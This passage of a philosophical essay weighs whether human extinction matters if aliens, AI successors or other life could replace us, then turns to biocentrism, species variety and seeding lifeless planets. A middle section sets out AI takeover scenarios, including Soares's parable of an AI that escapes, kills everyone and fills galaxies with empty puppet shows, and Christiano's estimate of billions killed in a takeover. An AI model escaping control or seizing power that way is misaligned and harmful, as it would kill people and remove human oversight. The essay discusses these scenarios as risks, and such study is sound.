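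Tabarrok adds that we could justifiably take bigger risks. Suppose a cautious policy would certainly give us a future worth *V*, while a bold one has a 50% chance of giving us a future worth 1.6*V* and a 50% chance of killing everybody. If nothing would replace us, the bold policy is worth 0.8*V*, so we should be cautious. With *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.8, the two policies are equally good, and with *q* at 0.99 and *r* at 1, the bold one is worth about 1.3*V*. Few people would want a government to reason like this about their lives, and the formula doesn't justify doing so, because it leaves out the harm to those who would die.

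### How likely replacement is

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were. With so many stars in the galaxy, it seemed there should be plenty of civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this seems paradoxical only because people fail to take uncertainty seriously. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of these planets on which life begins, the fraction of those on which it becomes intelligent, the fraction of intelligent civilisations that we could detect, and how long those last. Most people put in their best guess for each factor.

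A simplified example shows how single estimates can mislead. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use 0.1 for every factor, we get one civilisation per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few small factors are enough to make the whole product tiny.

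The real uncertainty is much greater, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and his colleagues let the rate vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Their average estimate is 27 million civilisations per galaxy, but their median is only 0.32, because a few very crowded possibilities pull up the average. They then considered, one at a time, several kinds of evidence that nobody is there:

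| Basis for the estimate | Alone in our galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Recombining other researchers' published guesses | 30% | 10% |
| The team's own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Own ranges, and no signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Own ranges, and nobody within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| Own ranges, and no galaxy-spanning civilisation in a survey of other galaxies | 66% | 54% |
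| Own ranges, and nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row depends on the assumption that civilisations can travel between stars and would settle wherever they went. Someone who doubts this should use one of the lower figures. But civilisations that never spread couldn't take our place either, so the last row is probably the most relevant to *q*. It leaves a 15% chance that anybody else exists in the observable universe. Even if they were sure to reach our resources and use them as well as we would, the loss from our extinction would still be 0.85*V*. On the figures in the third row, it would be at least 0.39*V*.

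Sandberg and colleagues also find that the silence is mainly evidence that life rarely begins, and only weak evidence that civilisations soon destroy themselves. So it gives us little reason to lower *V* on the grounds that humanity's future will be short.

But their model counts only civilisations that exist now, and others could arise later and still find most of the universe unused. In 2021 Robin Hanson argued that many will arise, because humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. The universe is about 14 billion years old, and many stars will burn for trillions of years. If intelligence requires, say, six unlikely steps in a row, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has roughly a million times the chance of completing them. Most civilisations should therefore appear far in the future, so we need to explain why we appeared so early. Hanson's explanation is that expanding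 civilisations will fill the universe before then and leave no room for latecomers. He thinks we don't see them yet because they spread so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do.

*Longtermist implications* quotes Jim Buhler's summary of this work and a 2022 study by Tristan Cook. On both estimates, we should expect to meet expanding aliens eventually if we spread into space, and others will fill our region if we don't. That would put *q* close to 1.

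Some other high estimates rely on the self-indication assumption, which *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) applies to the search for distant civilisations. Under this assumption, we should favour theories on which more observers like us exist. If two theories seem equally plausible, but one predicts a thousand times as many civilisations at our stage, we should think that one a thousand times as likely. Many philosophers reject this, because it seems to let us settle questions about the universe without looking at it. Ord told MacAskill in 2023 that he still thought we were probably alone in the part of the universe we can affect. If we gave equal weight to a *q* of 0.1 and a *q* of 0.95, our estimate would be about 0.5, and much of *V* would remain at stake.

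A replacement for humans might also evolve on Earth. Tabarrok suggests another primate or the octopus, and thinks a delay of ten million years would hardly matter on a cosmic timescale. Life has already begun here, which removes the greatest uncertainty about aliens. But hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution have produced only one species that builds telescopes, and whatever killed us might kill those species too.

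### Whether others would share our values

Moral realists believe there are facts about good and bad that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are right, intelligent aliens might discover that suffering is bad, much as they would discover that 17 is a prime number. A civilisation a million years older than ours might have got further, so *r* could be 1 or more. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists, among possible views of the far future, the similar idea that moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal. But it argues that advanced AI would let a civilisation preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, so aliens might fix their values permanently before they had finished thinking about them. They might also learn what was right and not do it, as people often do. If aliens have an 80% chance of finding the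 moral truth, an 80% chance of caring about it once they find it, and, if they do both, an 80% chance of doing so before their values become fixed, the chance of all three is about 51%.

Other philosophers think that value depends on the valuer's attitudes. On this view, when we estimate *r* we are judging the aliens' future by our own attitudes, and there is no independent truth that would lead them to share those attitudes. They might still have evolved similar values, because any social species needs ways to cooperate and to punish cheats. But they could have evolved different ways of doing so. A comment on *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* describes hypothetical tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

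The Earth's other animals give some idea of how much compassion might vary among intelligent species. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, suggested in 2015 that our replacements might be more compassionate than we are if they resembled bonobos, and much less so if they resembled chimpanzees or killer whales. Humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals, so a random replacement would probably be less compassionate. When a correspondent pointed out that a species couldn't colonise space without learning to cooperate, Tomasik replied that it might keep the peace through dictatorship or fierce loyalty to its own side, and have no compassion for outsiders. Anthony DiGiovanni, who also works on reducing suffering, notes in humanity's favour that we have extended moral concern from our own tribes to other people and, in part, to animals. He also cites genocide,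 factory farming and a degree of planned aggression unique among primates as evidence against us. He thinks no argument about this can be very reliable, because we have only one space-going species to study and it has barely started.

*Longtermist implications* therefore starts by assuming that humanity is a typical civilisation, so *r* is about 1 until we learn otherwise. This is sensible for a moral realist. A realist who puts *r* at 0.1 is claiming that humans are far better than most civilisations at finding moral truth or living by it, and critics can fairly call that claim egotistical if she has no evidence for it.

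A low *r* is much easier to defend for someone who thinks value depends on attitudes. She only has to believe that alien attitudes will differ from hers, which isn't boastful. But the aliens could value our future just as little without being mistaken, so her low *r*, like Panickssery's loyalty to her own kind, gives them no reason to want humans to survive.

A person who can't decide between these theories can average them. If she is 80% confident that other civilisations would end up with values as good as ours, and thinks their future would otherwise be worthless, her *r* is 0.8.

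### Successors that nobody chose

Shiller assumed that our artificial successors would have excellent lives because we would design them to. An AI that took over by accident might be very different. It would already be here and would probably use the available resources, so *q* would be close to 1 and nearly everything would depend on *r*. It might also reach distant galaxies before any aliens did, whereas an asteroid that killed us would leave those galaxies to them. Anyone reassured by the thought of aliens therefore has an extra reason to worry about AI.

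Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, thinks that *r* would be close to zero. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he says that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals reliably inherit the details of human morality. He has no objection to a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he expects something much duller, which could happen even if a mind's designers got nearly everything right. A mind with all our values except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might value the *feeling* of making discoveries or helping friends but not care whether it ever did either. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoyed them.

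Yudkowsky doesn't think that such a mind would correct itself, because by its own standards it would have made no error. He says our dislike of boredom is an accident of evolution, and that most possible minds would explore just enough to find a good option and then stick to it. People who trust the future to turn out well without us are relying on values that, as far as we know, exist only in human brains.

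His conclusion is strongest if the parts of a good life multiply instead of adding up. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 for consciousness, variety, truth and friendship. If we multiply the scores, a single zero makes the future worthless, but if we average them, it removes only a quarter of the value. Consciousness seems to work like a multiplier, since a future that nobody experiences has no welfare. Variety probably doesn't work this way. On the total view, a wonderful afternoon repeated a trillion times contains as much welfare as a trillion different, equally pleasant afternoons. Many people would still find the repetition a terrible waste, but they would be relying on a theory of value that others reject.

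Critics also object to Yudkowsky's picture of the AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett complains that people usually imagine an unaligned AI (one that isn't trying to do what people want) as a paperclip maximiser or a mind with random goals. He suspects that this stereotype explains why so many effective altruists expect a future run by such AIs to be worthless. A critic in the discussion of the post asked him what he thought humans and AIs would each spend their resources on. This is a better question than whether the AIs would be conscious, because conscious AIs could still use nearly all their resources for something that benefits nobody. The critic also expected beings who reflected a great deal to become more altruistic, which might be true of humans or AIs.

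Nate Soares wrote *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* in 2023 for people who call such worries narrow-minded. In his parable, AI engineers reassure one another that their system's goals will be complex and nothing like making paperclips. The system escapes, kills everyone, burns the stars of young alien civilisations for fuel, and fills galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures never say the same thing twice. The shows are complex but have no audience, because the AI never had feelings and has long since dismantled itself. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky say they want a future full of alien and artificial minds. But they think most possible minds don't share this wish, so giving one of them complete power would probably prevent all the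 others from existing. They want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once people understand how to do it well.

If Soares is right about what AI would do, the charges of speciesism and egotism don't apply. *Cosmopolitan value* likewise argues that the two sides of the paperclip debate disagree about what would happen, not about how many kinds of being to care for. But some people who welcome AI successors may also have different values. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares online, said that the post didn't engage with the views of people like Sutton and Hanson. As he describes their position, it would be better for humans if human values won, but we shouldn't make enormous sacrifices or keep AIs as slaves to ensure that they do. Our ancestors' values gave way to ours, and we are glad that they did. On this view, the sterile futures in the parables are unrealistic,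 and much of the parables' force depends on our finding those futures realistic.

Christiano's main objection was that AIs might care a little about what powerless creatures want, as humans do. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Soares doubted that humans have this kind of kindness. He said he might spend five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if the same money could turn them into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano thought most people would notice if the fish hated this plan and would try something else. Another participant wondered why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty.

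If an AI took over, slight kindness on its part could decide whether people survive, but it would hardly affect *r*. If the AI left humanity a trillionth of the universe's resources and turned the rest into puppet shows, we could live comfortably for a long time, but nearly all of *V* would still be lost. Kindness would raise *r* substantially only if the AI also wanted to create new beings whose lives went well, and it could be considerate to existing beings without wanting that. For example, one person in the discussion loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but didn't think a perfect world needed chickens.

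In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano considered whether an AI that doesn't do what we want could still be a good successor. According to *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, he separates this from whether the AI has moral status, though he thinks the two are subtly related. We might owe an AI kind treatment without having any reason to leave it the universe, just as a toddler has moral status but nobody would put him in charge of a power station. Christiano proposes a thought experiment in which we simulate civilisations to find out which would be good successors. He concludes that an aligned AI would still be preferable.

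This position leaves *r* open, and a high *r* could matter a great deal. Suppose that trying to build an aligned AI carries a 10% risk of destroying everything, that nobody else would replace us, and that success would give us *V*. The attempt is then worth 0.9*V*, so a successor with an *r* of 0.95 would be a better choice if it left living people unharmed. But to run Christiano's test, we would need to simulate a civilisation in enough detail to learn its values, which might make its members conscious. Many of them would probably live through wars and famines like ours for the sake of the test.

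## What other forms of life are worth

Humanity may never encounter aliens or artificial minds, but it already shares a planet with several million other species. Whether humanity's survival is good overall depends partly on what it does to them, and on whether they matter for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about how many of them matter in this way. Some give moral status only to beings that can feel, while biocentrists give it to every living thing. Ecocentrists think that species and ecosystems matter as wholes, beyond the individuals in them.

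### Which living things count

Singer's case against speciesism depends on his view that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests. Kicking a stone along a road does it no harm, because nothing can go well or badly for a stone, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. On this view, oak trees and bacteria are valuable only if they are useful or pleasing to beings that feel. Livermore (2024) defends the same boundary in *Valuing Diversity*, arguing that morality is concern for others and that an "other" must at least have a point of view of its own.

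Many people think this leaves out too much. It implies that a planet covered in ancient forest, but with no animals and no prospect of visitors, is worth no more than the Moon.

The American philosopher Paul Taylor would disagree about the forest. In *Respect for Nature* (1986) he calls every organism a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its parts and processes work together to keep it alive and let it reproduce. A drought can therefore be bad for a tree even if the tree doesn't mind. Taylor admits that this doesn't give us a reason to care about the tree, and he tries to supply one by describing our place in nature. He argues that humans belong to the community of life on the same terms as other living things, and depend on them to survive. Our ability to do mathematics doesn't make us superior, because it matters more than a cheetah's speed only by human standards. Taylor thinks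 that anyone who accepts this description will come to respect all living things equally.

Singer answers that plants "seek" light only in the sense that a river seeks the sea. If a tree has a good of its own, he says, we might as well say that the good of a guided missile is to blow itself up. Taylor replies that a missile gets its goals from the people who built it, while a tree's goals are its own. But it is hard to see why this matters if neither feels anything. Equal respect is also very hard to practise, since a course of antibiotics can kill more organisms than there are people on Earth. Livermore cites L. W. Sumner's worry that moral status given so widely becomes trivial. A biocentrist could give each bacterium very little weight, but would then have to explain why a human is worth so much more, and the obvious answers are that humans feel and think.

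Holmes Rolston thinks both views miss the most important thing. He sees a species as a form of life passed down over millions of years, which each organism carries for a short time. He calls extinction "superkilling" because it destroys the form as well as the individuals. He also thinks it would be strange to value organisms but not the ecosystems that produced them. In practice, this can mean killing animals to save plants. Rolston defended removing thousands of feral goats from San Clemente Island, off California, by shooting them if necessary, because they were eating a few endangered plant species to extinction.

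*Why Preserve Species?* (1980) asks whether keeping a species has any value beyond its consequences for the species' members. If a storm kills a thousand birds, they could be the last of their kind or come from several common species. If the birds were equally happy in both cases and nothing else depended on them, Singer would have to call the losses equal, but most people probably wouldn't. Their intuition doesn't show that a species has interests, though. According to Livermore, critics of ecocentrism say that species have only "apparent ends". Birds build nests and flee from hawks, and their species continues as a side effect.

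A more alarming objection is that if we may shoot goats to protect an ecosystem, it is unclear why we shouldn't shoot people, who do far more damage. Ecocentrists usually answer that individuals matter too. Owe (2022), in *Greening the Universe*, places the highest value on the Earth's whole living system and its history, but also values the wellbeing of the organisms in it. This makes the view much less frightening, but it now needs a way to weigh a forest against a person. Owe also suspects that much or all of nature is conscious. If she is right, a forest might pass Singer's test anyway.

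### The last man

Environmental ethics became a separate subject in the early 1970s, and it began by questioning human superiority and asking whether nature has value in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, some people in the field saw no need for these questions. They argued that people depend on nature, so a sensible concern for human welfare is already reason enough to condemn most environmental destruction. The Australian philosopher John Passmore, for example, argued that polluters injure other people and that conventional morality is enough to condemn them.

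In 1973, Richard Routley tested this kind of view by imagining the last man alive, who kills every animal and plant he can reach. We can suppose he does so painlessly. No other humans exist or ever will, so he harms none. Routley was attacking the principle that we may do whatever we wish as long as we don't harm others or irreparably harm ourselves. That principle permits what the last man does, at least if harming an animal means making it suffer. Routley thought the man's actions were plainly wrong, and concluded that we need a new ethic.

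Lamb (2018) points out in *The Last Man* that we can learn little about that ethic from the case. If the man acts wrongly, the principle is false. The reason his act is wrong can't be that somebody will need the plants and animals, because nobody will. But the case doesn't imply that trees have rights, or establish by itself that living things have final value. Routley tentatively considered a rule against doing anything that *would* harm people if any were around, though he wasn't satisfied with it.

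Our sense that the last man does wrong may have other explanations. He kills animals, and someone who agrees with Singer can say that even a painless death deprives a deer of the rest of a pleasant life. To exclude this, we can suppose that the animals are already gone and he destroys only plants. We may still be reacting to his character, since wanton destruction is an ugly trait even when it does no damage. To exclude that too, we can suppose that he dies quietly in his sleep and an asteroid burns the forests a week later. Anyone who no longer minds was objecting to his character, while anyone who still thinks something valuable has gone believes that plants, forests, or perhaps their beauty can be good without anyone to enjoy them.

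Philosophers have long disagreed about this. In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore described two worlds that no human could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. But by 1912, Lamb recounts, Moore had decided that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling. Livermore likewise sees no morally relevant difference between the two worlds.

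Defining "value" as value to humans doesn't settle the matter. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, object that people already understand the word and don't restrict it in that way, so the definition assumes what it is supposed to prove. Although only humans are discussing the burning forest, they can have opinions now about a time when they will be dead.

### Variety

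Someone could be sorry to lose a species of beetle without thinking that the species has interests, or that any beetle feels anything. She may simply think that a more varied world is better. Thomas Aquinas held a view of this kind in the thirteenth century. In a passage from his commentary on the *Sentences*, which First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference* reproduces, he grants that an angel is better than a stone, but denies that two angels are therefore better than an angel and a stone, since "two natures are better than one only". (Elsewhere he held that no two angels belong to the same species, which rather spoils the example.)

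Livermore tries to isolate the value of variety by imagining a society that sends out colony ships, each carrying a million frozen embryos. The society can put copies of the same million embryos on every ship, or put a different million on each, which is slower and means fewer colonies. He grants that different populations might be safer, since the same unforeseen problem would be less likely to ruin them all. But he stipulates that there would be enough extra copied colonies to give them more expected total welfare despite this risk, and that their inhabitants wouldn't mind having near-duplicates around other stars. If the different colonies still seem better in some way, the reason is presumably that people there would live in more varied ways.

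Livermore thinks variety matters only when it is variety of *experience*. On this view, the extinction of the Neanderthals was a grave loss because they probably experienced the world differently from us, but a rare orchid adds nothing unless it affects some animal's experience. He accepts that variety can conflict with fairness. If a medicine could save either people from a rare culture or the same number from a common one, variety would favour saving those from the rare culture, but he allows that equal respect might matter more. He thinks variety should count for more when we are deciding who will exist.

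Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, develops a related idea about numbers, that an extra person adds more value to a small population than to a large one. We can apply this to kinds. Suppose the first member of a kind adds an amount *a*, the second adds half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. A kind with *n* members is then worth

*a*(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*n*)

and the value of the world is the sum for all kinds. Let *a* be 10 for angels and 1 for stones. The second angel adds 5, so two angels are better than an angel and a stone, and Aquinas is wrong. But the eleventh angel adds only about 0.9, so once there are ten angels it is better to add a stone. To get Aquinas's verdict with only two, the second angel would have to add less than a tenth of what the first did.

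Suppose we can either keep a rare kind with 100 members, for which *a* is 2, or add 100 members to a common kind for which *a* is 10.

| Present size of the common kind | Value of adding 100 to it | Value of keeping the rare kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.5 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10.4 |

Keeping the rare kind is better whenever the common kind has at least 55 members. If the common kind has a million members, we would have to add about 1.8 million more to do as much good as keeping the rare kind.

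That is too much. If the common kind were people and the rare kind a species of frog, hardly anyone would put 100 frogs ahead of 1.8 million happy human lives. Variety should be counted in addition to welfare, not in place of it. Suppose we count everyone's welfare in full, at 10 for each common being and 2 for each rare one, and add 100 times the value from the formula. The rare kind is then worth 200 for its welfare and about 1,037 for variety. This is more than another 100 members of the common kind would add, but slightly less than another 124 would. A person who cares more or less about variety can change the multiplier.

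The formula resembles group prioritarianism, but it rewards variety and has nothing to do with fairness. It has the same problem of deciding what counts as a group. If every breed of dog is a separate kind, breeders can improve the universe with very little effort by creating new breeds. Livermore therefore uses a measure from the economist Martin Weitzman, in which, roughly, each new item adds more the less it resembles the items already there. A new breed of spaniel would then add almost nothing, while an octopus would add a great deal.

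### Whether a few humans would be enough

Variety gives people a reason to keep humanity even if other beings would be happier. Shiller, who wants artificial beings to replace us, considers the objection that our successors should preserve us, just as we preserve gorillas, pandas and blue whales although we don't think their lives are as good as ours. He agrees that filling the Earth with identical artificial creatures, however happy, would lose something valuable. But he thinks human variety is fairly limited, since we all have much the same bodies and goals, and designers could produce far more variety with the same resources. If natural variety is what matters, humans have been very bad for it, whereas a well-off artificial population could live on part of the Earth and let the rest return to nature.

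Designers could make varied minds, but it isn't clear that they would. Copying a successful mind is easier than designing a new one, just as the identical colonies were easier to build. Shiller's promise to give land back to nature is also hard to reconcile with his suggestion that artificial beings might replace all animals as well as humans.

He then says that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety, just as valuing disabled people doesn't permit us to disable anyone. Yet he also suggests keeping a token number of humans in small communities, which would mean creating worse-off beings for variety. The fairness argument is the weaker of the two, because disabling someone makes that person worse off, while people born into a small human community would not otherwise exist and could be glad of the life they had.

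The suggestion of keeping only a token number of humans is harder to answer. On the formula above, the first thousand humans contribute about a third as much variety as eight billion do, and the first million contribute over 60%, so anyone who values humanity only as one kind among many should be content with a rather small reserve. But the formula treats people as interchangeable. A thousand people couldn't keep thousands of languages alive, or all the religions, trades and ways of bringing up children that go with them. If these count as variety too, as they do for Livermore, a few villages would preserve much less of it than the formula implies. Even so, this is an argument for millions of people rather than trillions, and it would be weaker if our successors had more varied cultures than ours.

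### What humanity costs other life

All of this assumes that humans add more to the living world than they take from it. In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May (2018) doubts this and suggests that our extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. People are ruining ecosystems by changing the climate and taking over more land, and factory farms create vast numbers of animals for lives of misery. But humans also make art, do science and wonder at the world, which other animals can't do or do much less. May calls our extinction a tragedy because these things would be lost. Yet he asks how many people we would kill to save the works of Shakespeare, and answers that even one innocent person would be too many. If a bomb threatened the Louvre, few of us would save the paintings before the visitors. So he thinks the suffering we cause animals outweighs our achievements,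 unless animals have almost no moral worth.

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every human alive, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Most are chickens. Alison Mood and her colleagues estimated that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. That same year IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, reported that about a million of perhaps eight million animal and plant species face extinction, many within decades.

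Which figure matters more depends on whether we value individual animals or species. Singer would be most troubled by the farms, and Rolston by the million species. Broiler chickens belong to one of the safest species on Earth, so the farms barely matter if we count only the loss of species.

May's examples are less decisive than they look. We wouldn't shoot anyone to save *Hamlet*, but few people call it murder when a government builds an opera house with money that could have saved many lives if spent on malaria nets. His comparison also leaves out the happiness of the people who would have lived. He is right that people who never exist have no lives to sacrifice. But he counts the absence of music as a loss even though nobody would be there to miss it, so it is odd that he doesn't count the absence of good lives as well.

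May also assumes that the damage will continue. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why we shouldn't stop destroying the world instead. This is obviously good advice, but May could accept it and still predict that we won't follow it, and in 2018 he saw no reason to expect that we would. He returned to the subject in a book, *Should We Go Extinct?*, and in a passage that Delight Springs (2026) quotes, he claims only that the idea is perhaps "not so crazy".

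May's defenders and critics both have to consider what would happen to animals without us. May concedes that nature is hardly peaceful. Animals starve, parasites eat them from the inside, and most of the young in many species die within days of birth. No other species on Earth can reduce this suffering on a large scale. People have occasionally done so, mostly by accident. By 2011 vets had eradicated rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle but also buffalo, giraffes and wildebeest. Livermore imagines a much bigger project that would give wild animals contraceptives and give predators vegetarian food and toys that behave like prey.

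If people ever deliberately reduced suffering in the wild, the benefit could eventually outweigh the harm of factory farming. Suppose factory farming goes on for another 300 years and then ends, and that afterwards people reduce suffering in the wild each year by a thousandth of what the farms now cause in a year. It would take them 300,000 years to make up for those 300 years of farming. This leaves out the suffering that farms have already caused, because our extinction wouldn't undo it. If there is only a one in ten chance that people will ever try, the expected benefit would take three million years to equal the harm, which is still a short time compared with how long the Earth may remain habitable. But people might also take factory farming with them wherever they went, and then more time would only make things worse.

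This reply to May requires beings with our abilities and more compassion than we have usually shown, but they needn't be human. It also appeals mainly to people who agree with Singer. Livermore doubts that we should manage nature, even if doing so would relieve suffering more cheaply than humane farming rules, because half-tamed animals would probably live less varied lives. Others think that respecting wild animals means leaving them alone. An ecocentrist like Rolston sees predation as part of what makes an ecosystem valuable, and so would think humans had ruined a savannah where every lion ate vegetarian pellets and chased a mechanical antelope.

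## Whether life should be spread to lifeless worlds

Someone who would leave the lions on an existing savannah alone might still want new savannahs on planets where nothing has ever lived. Most people who hope that life will spread expect humans to spread with it, so it is hard to tell how much of their hope is love of life and how much is love of ourselves. Directed panspermia, the deliberate sending of living organisms to lifeless worlds, separates these motives because the organisms would be microbes and no human would need to follow. The people who launched them would die long before they arrived.

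### What Gros and Mautner propose

*Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros, 2016) describes the German physicist Claudius Gros's plan, the Genesis project. Astronomers would look for planets that stay habitable for perhaps a few hundred million to two billion years, which may be too short for complex life to evolve there unaided. Robotic probes would inspect the planets, make microbes in an on-board gene laboratory, and release them. Gros says the project is not for human benefit. In a press release, *The Genesis project* (2016), he says it would let us "give life something back".

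*Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (Gros, 2019) describes a craft weighing a few tonnes that could travel at about a three-hundredth of the speed of light and brake with the magnetic field of a superconducting loop 50 kilometres in radius. It would take thousands of years to reach even nearby stars, and would then drop tiny capsules from orbit. Gros suggests aiming for rocky planets around small red stars. These stars are much brighter when young, and their light may split a planet's water into hydrogen, which escapes, and oxygen, which mostly stays. Making the parts of a cell takes about 13 times as much energy when oxygen is present, so life might never begin on such a planet, even though organisms from elsewhere could thrive there. Nobody has yet confirmed that any planet is like this.

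Life on Earth had begun by about 3.5 billion years ago. The common ancestor of all organisms whose cells have nuclei, including plants and animals, lived less than 2 billion years ago, and most animal groups appeared around 540 million years ago. Gros would skip the first stage by sending some cells with nuclei, but at Earth's pace animals would still take well over a billion years to appear. He expects a faster pace, and on his Goethe University Frankfurt web page he estimates a few hundred million years for complex multicellular life. The press release gives between a few tens of millions and a hundred million years for the planet's development. The shorter times are most believable for planets that already have oxygen, since animals on Earth had to wait for it, but nobody knows what else delayed them.

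The chemist Michael Mautner has proposed seeding other solar systems with life since the 1970s, at first with Greg Matloff. Solar sails or comets would carry microbes, along with hardy plant spores and the cysts of microscopic animals. He says that seeding a few hundred solar systems would be enough to make life secure and would leave hundreds of billions untouched.

### A family of genes and proteins

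Mautner defends the plan in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009). In his "biotic ethics", he values the process that all known organisms share, in which genes make proteins and proteins help copy the genes. In his "panbiotic ethics", he adds that there should be as much of this life as possible, measured in kilogram-years, the mass of living matter multiplied by the time it lasts. A 60-kilogram person who lives for 80 years contributes at most 4,800 kilogram-years, slightly less than five tonnes of algae living for one year. Mautner also says that the quality of life matters and that we may prefer conscious life, but he presents this preference as a human point of view.

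One of his arguments is that all organisms behave as if they were trying to survive and reproduce, so this is, in effect, the purpose of life, and we share it because we are alive. But the fact that organisms tend to do something doesn't give us a reason to do it, and a nun who has no children, for example, isn't making a mistake about biology.

He also argues that life is uniquely complex, and that it could not exist if the laws of physics had been slightly different. These are better reasons to admire life, but they would apply just as well to alien organisms not based on genes and proteins, and perhaps to machines that built copies of themselves. Mautner doesn't extend his concern to machines or consider whether robots that replaced humans would be happy. He says that replacing humans with robots would eliminate biological life, and that control should stay with biological brains, which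 have an interest in keeping organic life going.

Genes and proteins are special in that they are ours. Mautner often speaks of "our family" of gene and protein life, and points out that we share half our genome with yeast and over 90% with mice. So his ethics is partly loyalty, like Panickssery's preference for her own kind, but to a much larger family. Like hers, it gives outsiders no reason to share it, so a conscious robot needn't agree that a galaxy of algae would be better than a galaxy of robots.

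Still, this loyalty is far from egoism, since yeast cannot repay us. Egotism is a more realistic worry. Mautner hopes that spreading life will give human existence a cosmic purpose, and some people might care more about having that purpose than about the life itself. They could ask themselves how they would feel if another civilisation had already seeded the galaxy with organisms much like ours. Disappointment would show that they wanted to be the ones who spread life, since someone who loves life should be delighted that it was already there.

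Owe is loyal more specifically to the continuing story of life on and from the Earth. She thinks humans should act as its stewards, because no other species can take it to other worlds, and that it would be wrong to deny all future life this chance because a few generations of one species behaved badly. But she doesn't think sending microbes is enough, because life would have to begin again almost from nothing, when we could send whole working ecosystems tested over billions of years. She would prefer to make other planets suitable for many of the Earth's species, or to build large habitats in space, while leaving billions of planets as they are.

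Owe rejects the belief that humans matter more than the rest of nature, yet she says that Earth's nature should usually come before nature elsewhere, with special considerations if there is life there. This is also partiality. It resembles the wish to continue one's own lineage, with the whole living Earth as the lineage, and it is similarly hard to justify to outsiders. Her argument from variety doesn't have this weakness, because an alien could also ask, as she does, how a future with only one kind of being could be better than one with trillions of kinds.

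### Sivula's two variables

*The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula 2022) begins with the case for spreading life. The Earth will be habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red stars will shine for trillions. If life is valuable in itself and rare in our galaxy, and if humanity might die out before it sends any, then we have at least some duty to send it soon. To support the claim about value, Sivula adapts Routley's story of the last man, who destroys things that would otherwise have lived. In Sivula's version, the last woman alive knows that everything on Earth will die painlessly after her. She could save some fragments of life with a fair amount of effort, but doesn't bother. Sivula expects most of us to think she acts wrongly. This is less obvious than in the last man's case, but people who don't blame her may still think that something valuable has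 been lost.

How strong the duty is depends on two variables. One is which theory of value is correct. Anthropocentrism gives final value only to humans. What Sivula calls strong biocentrism gives it to every living thing, as Taylor does, and weak biocentrism gives it only to some, such as complex or sentient organisms. The other variable is how common life already is. The combinations work out roughly as follows:

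| What has final value | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | Complex life is common too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Little reason to seed | Little reason to seed | Little reason to seed |
| Complex or sentient life | Seed, aiming for complex life | Seed, aiming for complex life | Little reason, unless the Earth's life is special |
| Every living thing | Very strong reason to seed | Seed if variety matters, otherwise unclear | Unclear |

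In the top row, the money would be better spent on keeping humans alive, though people might still choose to seed planets for the challenge or to feel less alone. In the bottom right corner, biocentrists could disagree about whether more life is always better or whether there is no point in adding to a galaxy already full of life. Sivula borrows the word "originism" for the view that life that shares our origin matters more. An originist might seed planets even in such a galaxy. A strong biocentrist who counts all living things equally can't be an originist, so Mautner has to choose between the two views.

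Ecocentrists could support or oppose seeding. It would create whole new ecosystems, but Rolston thinks that even lifeless planets such as Jupiter deserve respect, and he calls it "Earth chauvinism" to value the Earth and disvalue them. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist, replies that if you had to destroy either a planet with life or a lifeless one, you would presumably destroy the lifeless one. The objection that a seeded ecosystem would be artificial seems weak, because few of us would think less of the rainforests if we learned that aliens had seeded the Earth four billion years ago.

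Nobody knows which square of the table we are in, so Sivula compares what we could gain and lose. Seeding would do an enormous amount of good in some squares and only waste resources in the others, so it looks like a good bet even if life is probably common. This reasoning works only if new life is never bad. The middle row includes people who value sentient life, but many of them value it only when it goes well. By their standards, seeding could be far worse than a waste of resources.

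### Life that may already be there

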